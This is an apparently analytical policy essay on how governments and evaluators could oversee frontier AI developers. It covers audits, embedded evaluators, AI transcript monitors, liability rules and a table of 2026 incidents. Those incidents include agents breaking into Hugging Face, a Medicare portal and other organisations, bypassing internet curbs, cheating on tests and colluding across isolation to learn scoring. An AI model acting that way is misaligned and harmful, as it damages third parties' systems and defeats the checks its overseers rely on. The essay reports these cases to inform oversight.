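*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company might release three between annual audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each audit list the assumptions behind its findings, and that the findings lapse when an assumption stops being true. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review, and automated checks would monitor for smaller changes in between.

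What auditors can see matters as much as how often they visit. If the Illinois auditors see only what an AAL-1 auditor sees, they will not be able to tell whether a developer follows its own safety policies. A fixed annual visit also allows a developer to behave well only until the inspector has left, as in Dresher's inspection game.

### Internal audit

A company can also inspect itself. Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board, so the managers they examine can't easily suppress the findings. Listed companies, banks and public bodies have used them for decades. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any such checking at frontier developers covered the whole organisation. Outside specialists tested particular models, and security firms certified particular systems, but hardly anyone checked whether a developer was following its safety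 framework.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, requires signatories to make a person or team responsible for checking that they manage serious risks adequately. That person or team must report to the board or its equivalent. Companies may use their own staff or an outside firm for this work.

Gomez and colleagues describe three things that internal auditors could examine:

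- the model, including whether its safeguards work and whether tests for dangerous capabilities are reliable;
- the systems around the model, such as access controls, logs and protection for the weights;
- the way the company governs itself, including who can delay a release and whether warnings reach the board.

Checks on models give the most direct evidence, but they are expensive, can delay a release, and go out of date fastest. Checks on governance are cheaper, and they stay valid longer because a company's committees change less often than people find new ways to misuse its models. However, they reveal the least about what a model can do. These differences suggest running each kind of check at a different interval. Software could check access logs continuously, while auditors review release procedures quarterly and the board's role once a year.

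Internal auditors can see more than almost any outsider, because the company has less reason to fear that they will leak its secrets. But they are also less independent, because they depend on the company for their salaries. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work on how hard it is to stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders. One compromise is to put an employee in charge and bring in outside specialists for particular reviews.

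To a regulator, all of this is inspection by the developer. A board might accept a risk that the public would find unacceptable, and it has no general duty to tell anyone what its auditors found. The regulator benefits directly only if it can read the auditors' reports, though it also benefits indirectly if they notice an incident that the company must then report.

### Evaluators inside the company

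On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. At the same time, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same and to give the evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which they would work with independent auditors or evaluators.

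#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR access like that of its own employees. Anthropic said the aim was for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information, or details of how the models are built.

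Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can remove narrowly defined kinds of information from a report, and METR can object publicly without revealing what the company took out. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking much more control over what evaluators published, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

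Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is the only organisation in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is working under these terms on the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval.

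On 5 November, METR published its first detailed account of what close access can reveal, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, described this work as separate from the September pledge. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

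METR could publish that conclusion freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the risks that METR was worried about. He may be right, but the public still has to trust METR, much as METR would have had to trust Anthropic if it had not seen the evidence.

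Greater access may bring more redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to the company's internal risk report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto the entire review but removed nothing from it. METR's November team had weaker formal restrictions and saw far more, but could publish much less of what it saw.

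#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, giving four organisations separate jobs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the other three organisations' work. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) and will separately assess the company's monitoring. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers.

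Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms, and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment. It controls its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI has not released. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

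A six-week review of selected material is probably closest to AAL-1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, though access to transcripts and a safety case goes somewhat beyond that level. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is deeper and would probably count as AAL-2 or a little more, but not AAL-3, because an AAL-3 auditor could examine anything.

In the commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's September commitment. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the American broadcaster NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work (NPR, via Boise State Public Radio). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen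 these relationships over time.

Evaluators who work in a company's offices can hear alarms from worried employees as well as carry out patrols. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. An employee who feared retaliation would be unwise to approach an evaluator under these rules, though a company could reasonably want them to protect its secrets. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

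### For and against resident inspectors

Leicht argues that only someone permanently inside a company can notice some of the most important risks in time. A developer may make its critical mistake months before release, when it designs a training run. An inspector who reads the company's messages, eats in its cafeteria and talks to its executives could learn of the plan while there was still time to change it. He prefers outside evaluators to officials for this job, partly because staff already know and trust them, and partly because he thinks permanent government agents inside private companies would be too intrusive.

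Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks this comparison makes Anthropic look worse, because big banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. Six people with an employee's access also receive an employee's volume of documents, and could spend most of their time reading. He still prefers six inspectors to none. Bank examiners also work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR can only publish.

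Inspectors who spend months at a company may come to see things as its staff do. They share an office and many interests with the staff, and some may hope to work for the company one day. Apollo, for example, had already worked with OpenAI on testing its methods for preventing models from scheming. Such experience makes an evaluator more competent but may also make it more lenient.

Refusing payment helps, and both METR and Transluce did so. But organisations that study frontier models also value access to them, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator back. Leicht thinks this is the greater problem for now, because developers choose whether to have evaluators and which ones. If the government required evaluations, evaluators would be freer to criticise. He also suggests rotating evaluators and developing more organisations that can do the work, though he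 admits that evaluators would still have blind spots and that the government would need some expertise to oversee them.

METR has shown at least one sign of independence from Anthropic so far. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. A captured inspector would have had little reason to publish that. But the relationship was new, and any tendency to adopt the company's view would presumably take longer to develop.

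Nobody outside the companies has a duty to act on what embedded evaluators find. Leicht proposes that the White House ask evaluators to investigate when something looks wrong, then telephone the company if it wants a change. The evaluators would know whom to call in an emergency but would have no power to give orders. Leicht offers this as a stopgap until Congress passes a law, and the arrangement depends heavily on who is in the White House.

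### How far measurement lags behind the models

An inspector with complete access still needs a way to measure what a model can do. One of the best-known measures is METR's time horizon. METR gives a model many tasks, records how long skilled people take to complete each one, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The measure works only if there are enough tasks around that length. When a model reached a time horizon of about 16 hours in 2026, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long or longer. METR could tell that the model was very capable, but it had too few long tasks to measure how capable. The problem is hard to avoid, because a task that takes an expert a month is expensive to design and even more expensive to time.

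In June 2026, METR estimated the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, could complete unaided. The estimate ranged from 11 hours (a little over a working day) to more than 270 (nearly seven working weeks), depending on how METR scored cheating. Models sometimes cheat by exploiting the test instead of doing the task, and the tester has to decide whether to count that as failure, success or neither. If a law had required extra safeguards for any model that could do a week's work unaided, METR's result would not have settled whether the law applied.

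METR's November assessment at Anthropic measured how fast the company's models were improving. METR found that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

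These inspectors had months of access, unpublished data and the company's cooperation, and they still couldn't rule out that progress was as little as 1.3 times or as much as 3 times its earlier rate. If the central estimate of a doubling is right, Anthropic made as much progress during the eleven-week assessment as it used to make in 22 weeks, and an inspector working at the same speed as before would be falling behind.

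### Using AI to inspect AI

Inspectors could keep up partly by using AI themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose automating audit procedures where possible and having software monitor systems between visits. They also suggest that an AI system could read material too sensitive for the auditors and give them only a summary or an answer to a specific question. This might ease the disputes over secrecy, since the auditor could learn whether a training run broke a rule without learning how the company had trained the model.

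AI may help oversight most by reading transcripts. Suppose a developer has 10 million transcripts of its models' work, and 100 of them show serious misbehaviour. An AI reader that catches 90% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag about 10,090, including 90 bad ones. Six people, each reading 100 transcripts a day, could check all the flagged transcripts in 17 working days, whereas reading all 10 million would take them more than 60 years. They would miss ten bad transcripts, and fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct, but without the AI reader they would find almost no bad transcripts in the same 17 days.

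Whether a government could rely on such a system depends partly on administrative law, which limits how much of its job an agency can delegate. In United States Telecom Association v. FCC (2004), a federal appeals court held that an agency can use outsiders to gather facts or give advice, but can't let them make its decisions unless Congress has allowed it. The case concerned state regulators, and courts might treat software differently. By analogy, though, an agency could fairly safely use an AI system to flag suspicious transcripts for an official, but it would be legally risky to let the system decide by itself whether a company had broken the law.

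There is a reasonable case for using AI to do some of the inspection. Officials already rely on instruments they could not build, such as emissions monitors, provided that someone has shown them to be accurate. An AI inspector would apply the same test to every developer, would not be influenced by the prospect of a job at one, and would work at night. Human inspectors are also inconsistent, and an agency that refuses to use AI may leave most of the evidence unread.

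One argument against AI inspectors is that their findings may be hard to justify. American courts expect an agency to explain its decisions and can overturn a decision that it can't justify. A high risk score is a weak explanation if nobody can say why the AI inspector gave it, and the company would struggle to contest it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors in an audit, which requires findings specific enough to dispute. Another argument is that if an AI inspector wrongly clears a dangerous model, it is unclear whom the public should blame, since the official formally in charge may only be approving what the software recommends.

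Developers could also learn to satisfy an AI inspector. Peterson warns that stable review criteria teach people what passes. This is a particular risk with software, because a company that obtained a copy of the inspector could run it privately until its own system passed. Changing the tests regularly would help, though it would make inspections somewhat less consistent. Using several AI inspectors from different developers would also help, since they would be less likely to miss the same problems.

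For now, there are few AI inspectors to choose from. The systems best able to understand a frontier model are usually other frontier models, which are built by the companies under inspection. Anthropic gave METR free use of AI for its November assessment, and METR used most of it to analyse the data. The arrangement was probably harmless, since METR's researchers could check the analysis. It would matter more if they could not do or check the task themselves.

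## Which kind of oversight caught the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI systems at several developers broke into other organisations' computers during training and testing, or took other actions that nobody had authorised. These incidents are a rough test of which kind of oversight notices trouble. The table sorts them by what brought them to light: an alarm from a victim, a reporter or another outsider; a patrol by a government body; or the developer's review of its own systems and records. (Lupia and McCubbins would also count a developer's report to a government as an alarm, but the developer has to discover the incident first.)

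| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When outsiders knew | Time from event to outside knowledge | What caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July | 5 days | Alarm |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Spring | Unclear | Before the press report | Early September | Months | Alarm (press) |
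| Google's incident | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | 3–5 months | Alarm (press) |
| OpenAI model enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September | 84 days | Self-review |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | Anthropic | Late July | 30 July | 3–4 months for the earliest | Self-review |
| Meta's incident | Unclear | Apparently Meta | Unclear | By 8 August | Months | Apparently self-review |
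| OpenAI training run | 20 September | OpenAI | 20–25 September | By 25 September | 5 days at most | Self-review |
| Unsanctioned actions in UK government tests | 25–28 July | UK AI Security Institute | Unclear | Early August | About a week | Patrol |

The table includes only incidents that somebody noticed and made public, so it can't be used to work out what share of incidents each method catches. Outsiders may know about most of the incidents in 2026 or almost none, depending on whether there were a dozen or a thousand. The sample is also small, and many of the dates come from the companies. OpenAI appears most often, which may partly reflect how widely it has searched its records, since a developer that never looked would have nothing to disclose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in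 which major developers' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from tests or fabricated results.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring, which uses language models to pick out real threats from routine security signals, had flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and reported the attack to law enforcement. It had good evidence of a serious incident but did not know whose model was responsible.

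OpenAI found out separately that its own agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a security alert on 19 July led staff to investigate unusual activity in the company's systems, which they connected to Hugging Face the next day. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), drawing on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it was behind the attack when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them. The public knew about the attack four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

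In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the activity on OpenAI's network, but the alert came six days after the main attack on Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face announced it.

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after the agents caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, fixed the faults it knew about, and soon resumed testing. The people leading that response did not know about the message board or realise what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Employees had seen the danger more than six weeks before the attack,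 but the information did not reach anyone who both understood it and could stop the tests.

Better monitoring might also have prevented the attack. OpenAI already had AI monitors that read its models' reasoning during many training runs, but it did not use them on the tests that led to the attack. It says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI has since used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitors, so the versions available in July might have done worse. But the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, so OpenAI's claim is plausible. In the terms of an inspection game, the inspection rate for these tests was zero, although the probability that an inspection would detect the behaviour may have been high.

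### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI asked an internal model to research spending on medicines. The model gained access to non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the government agency Services Australia. The Australian government didn't notice. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review its earlier training and testing.

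Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government later released. (It dates the breach to the early hours of 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.) The delay had several parts:

- It took up to 55 days for OpenAI's security team to record the breach, which it had done by 12 August.
- OpenAI then waited at least another 29 days before emailing Services Australia on 10 September.
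- The email sat unread for about a day and a half.
- Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency.
- The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

A strict reporting deadline could have removed most of the 29 days but none of the first 55. Neither California's nor New York's definition of a reportable incident seems to cover a breach like this one.

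OpenAI also sent its alarm to an unsuitable inbox, one where members of the public can send cybersecurity tips. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it tended to receive hoaxes. Services Australia initially rated the impact of the breach as low.

OpenAI's report was also inaccurate. In its email of 10 September, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays a statement from later that month, lists credentials among what the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, and both accounts said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Still, an agency that relied on the first email would have underestimated the breach. Services Australia could check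 some of what OpenAI told it against its own logs.

Some of the later secrecy came from Services Australia. On 18 September, its head of information security wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. The agency was still investigating, and publishing details of a vulnerability too early can help other attackers. The public found out when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September, almost two weeks after OpenAI's email.

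Hugging Face noticed an intrusion within days, while Services Australia missed one for almost three months. The cases aren't fully comparable, because hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face and were much easier to notice than one model looking for statistics. Still, the comparison suggests that governments can't count on victims to raise the alarm, even when the victim is a government agency. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia would also investigate why its own systems failed to detect the breach.

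According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), OpenAI accepted that the breach might never have come to light without its email. The company had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about its agents' activity. Knowing how many of them had already noticed something would help estimate how often victims can raise an alarm, though some of the activity was minor. For instance, the agents seem to have downloaded only public material from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's website.

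### One alarm, several reviews

Anthropic's breaches came to light in a similar way. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that the company reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosure in July. It found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April and that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July.

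Freedman and Hadfield argue that if either company had stayed silent, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents or required anyone to disclose them. They are campaigning for a bill that would create such institutions, called independent verification organisations. Their argument is strong for Anthropic's breaches, which apparently nobody outside the company had noticed. It is weaker for the attack on Hugging Face, which the victim had already announced, although the public might never have learned which developer was responsible. An independent verifier also might not have noticed either incident, because an organisation that checks whether a company's safety plans are adequate does not necessarily monitor its logs while an incident is happening.

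The Medicare and Anthropic cases count as self-review in the table, but neither developer was reviewing its old records on a regular schedule. Both began doing so after Hugging Face detected an attack and OpenAI admitted causing it. One alarm therefore exposed several incidents at two companies, including some whose victims had never complained. Lupia and McCubbins's models leave out this benefit of alarms because each alarm in them concerns a single proposal. Because the alarm prompted both reviews, the self-review rows are weak evidence that developers find their own mistakes without prompting.

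Meta's case was public by early August, when Freedman and Hadfield mentioned it alongside the others. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, like Anthropic, disclosed incidents months after they happened.

### Incidents that the press revealed

Journalists can raise an alarm when the victim hasn't noticed a problem and the developer prefers not to discuss it. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that OpenAI officials knew but had chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. CNA adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an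 intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had reported them. Similarly, Google confirmed its May incident in September, after a press report.

A dormant website has few users to complain, and its owner may not be paying attention. Reporters can help detect incidents in such cases, but they choose stories that will interest readers, and they have no right to see a company's records. They also find it easier to cover a company that is already in the news, so the number of press reports about a developer is a poor guide to how many incidents it has had.

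The report about the wiki seems to have changed OpenAI's behaviour. The company said it would develop criteria for disclosing unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach, and on 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports. One concerned a test in October 2025, about 11 months earlier, in which a model uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite the file as a source. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for publishing reports. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but it set no deadline for larger investigations.

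Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting a third party go on the slowest track, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as it can. The slow track is reasonable because victims may need time to repair their systems, but it leaves the incidents that matter most to outsiders without a deadline. The Medicare breach was not among the six reports, though OpenAI had known about it for at least five weeks.

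OpenAI disclosed its next incident much faster. On 20 September, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run, and the company's account was public by 25 September. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had begun to require monitoring of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. This monitoring may have helped, but one fast disclosure under intense public attention is weak evidence of what the company would do in a quieter year.

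### Tests by the UK government

The only government patrol in the table was a set of 122 test runs that the UK AI Security Institute carried out from 25 to 28 July. The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, without having to wait for a victim to notice something or for a developer to search its records. It reported the results within about a week, a delay about a twelfth as long as in the Medicare case.

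Tests like these can show that a model tends to act without permission, but they can't show that it has already done so at a developer. The institute could have run thousands of tests without discovering that a different model had entered an Australian website in June.

The number of runs also limits what testers can find. The institute saw unsanctioned actions in about 8% of its runs. At that rate, 35 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If a model misbehaves only once in 10,000 runs, a 95% chance requires about 30,000 runs, and 122 runs have about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. The July evaluations at OpenAI involved tens of thousands of agents. Developers run their models far more often than any government does, so rare misbehaviour is likely to appear first inside a developer.

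### What followed the alarms

OpenAI asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they worked unpaid at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

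OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to obtain the answers to a test. After investigating, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. This matters for preventing another attack, because better protection for the answers might not have removed the agents' reason for breaking in.

An alarm triggered this inspection, but the company under inspection chose the scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat were all out of scope. The investigators therefore couldn't examine why the warning in May had not led to action. OpenAI could also redact anything non-public, though Wijk and colleagues said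 that, except where they noted it, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* suggested on the forum LessWrong that, for serious enough incidents, the law should require access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes.

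OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it strengthened its security. Under its new rules, staff who receive the most severe kind of alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. After the September incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. It made these costly pauses in response to alarms, but it decided when they would begin and end.

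In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack, a clear case of a legislator responding to an alarm. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is harder to classify. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. If so, the attack can't have prompted it, although some other complaint might have. It may be closer to a patrol than any other government inquiry described here.

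Australia responded to OpenAI's email with several inquiries. A taskforce led by the prime minister's department began reviewing how the government handles such incidents, and the Australian Signals Directorate assisted a separate forensic investigation. The government also sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing that Sam Altman had declined to attend. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that Kwon promised immediate notification in future, said that OpenAI was reviewing its tests back to November 2025, and supported mandatory reporting of breaches.

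The hearing let politicians question the company in public, but much of what they heard still relied on developers' reviews of themselves. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the hearing it had searched its transcripts and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems.

The government's own records were easier to obtain. On 23 November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. They revealed delays within the government as well as at OpenAI. The taskforce's findings will inform the AI safety legislation that the government hopes to introduce in 2027.

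## Choosing between rules in advance and penalties afterwards

In designing its planned AI safety law, the Australian government has the same basic choice as with any other dangerous activity. It can require precautions in advance, or let developers choose their own precautions and make them pay for any harm they cause. Economists call these approaches safety regulation and liability. Most legal systems use both, so the harder question is how to combine them.

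### Shavell's comparison

The best-known comparison comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a journal published the following year, names four considerations:

- whether the government or the private party knows more about the risk;
- whether the party that causes the harm could pay for all of it;
- whether it might escape a lawsuit;
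- how much each system costs to run.

He concludes that existing law broadly reflects these considerations. It relies mainly on liability to control the activities behind typical lawsuits, and it directly constrains activities that seriously threaten health or the environment.

#### Who knows more

Under liability, a company that knows a cheap way to prevent harm has a reason to use it, even if no official has heard of it. A regulator who knows less than the company may require a useless test and overlook a useful one. Frontier developers know far more about their models than governments do, which favours liability.

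However, the effect of liability depends on what the developer believes about the risk, and developers have gaps in their knowledge too. OpenAI, for example, was slow to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A government that collected incident reports from every developer could also notice a danger that each of them had seen only once.

#### Whether the developer can pay

Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $50 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $100 million, so the precaution is worth twice its price. But a developer with only $20 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected damages are only $20 million. If it cares only about money, it will decline the precaution.

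Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Higher damages wouldn't change its decision, because it already stands to lose everything it has. Liability would make the precaution worthwhile only if the company had at least $50 billion in assets.

The limit also distorts which precautions a developer takes. Suppose an emergency shutdown system would reduce the harm from an accident from $100 billion to $30 billion, but leave the accident just as likely. The system would prevent $70 million of expected harm, yet the developer would pay nothing for it, because either amount would bankrupt the company.

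A developer may be able to pay far less in damages than its market value. Much of that value reflects hopes for future profits, which could vanish after a catastrophe. And if a disaster killed most people, there might be no courts left to award damages.

Legislatures can require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that both requirements can improve companies' decisions, but may also keep companies with few assets out of worthwhile activities. Insurance makes companies more careful if the insurer can observe their precautions, but can make them less careful otherwise.

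In the example, an insurer that could see whether the developer had taken the $50 million precaution would charge about $100 million for full coverage without it and almost nothing with it, so the developer would take the precaution. An insurer that couldn't tell would charge the same price either way, and the developer would have even less reason to be careful than without insurance, because its own $20 billion would no longer be at risk. Insurers therefore face the same capability gap as government inspectors, and they would also need to be able to pay $100 billion.

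#### Whether anyone will sue

A developer pays damages only if someone sues it and wins. If the accident had a 40% chance of leading to a successful lawsuit, the developer's expected damages would fall from $20 million to $8 million.

AI developers could escape lawsuits for several reasons. A victim may not notice the harm, as in the Medicare case, or may not know whose model was responsible, as Hugging Face initially didn't. When a flaw slightly harms millions of people, each may lose too little to make suing worthwhile.

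Courts can sometimes correct for this by awarding larger damages. If victims of $1 billion accidents win only 40% of the time, awards of $2.5 billion would restore the full deterrent. But this doesn't work when the harm already exceeds the developer's assets.

#### What each system costs to run

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation. Shavell (2012) points out that regulators check compliance whether or not harm has occurred, whereas under a negligence rule, a court examines a company's conduct only after harm. This makes negligence cheaper to enforce and means courts should examine each case in more detail than regulators do.

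The saving is large when a regulator would otherwise have to watch thousands of companies, but there are far fewer frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues put the price of a moderately thorough audit at roughly $1 million, so auditing ten developers each year would cost about $10 million a year. That is a tenth of the expected harm from the one model in the example.

Liability is therefore a reasonable default for harms that a developer can pay for and victims can trace to it. The case for rules in advance is much stronger for catastrophes, where a developer's inability to pay matters more than its superior knowledge.

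### Why rules and liability can work together

Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), finds that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount. A regulator who can't tell how dangerous each company is has to set one standard, which will be too strict for some companies and too lax for others. Liability is too weak when companies can't pay for the harm they cause or may escape a lawsuit. Using both generally works better, because the standard sets a floor and the threat of a lawsuit pushes the more dangerous companies above it. Combining them helps less if the most dangerous companies are also the ones that couldn't pay for the harm they might cause.

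*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) gives a different reason to use both rules and penalties, which applies even if companies can always pay and victims always sue. Under a negligence rule, a company pays damages only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have, but it has to choose its precautions before it knows how much care the court will require.

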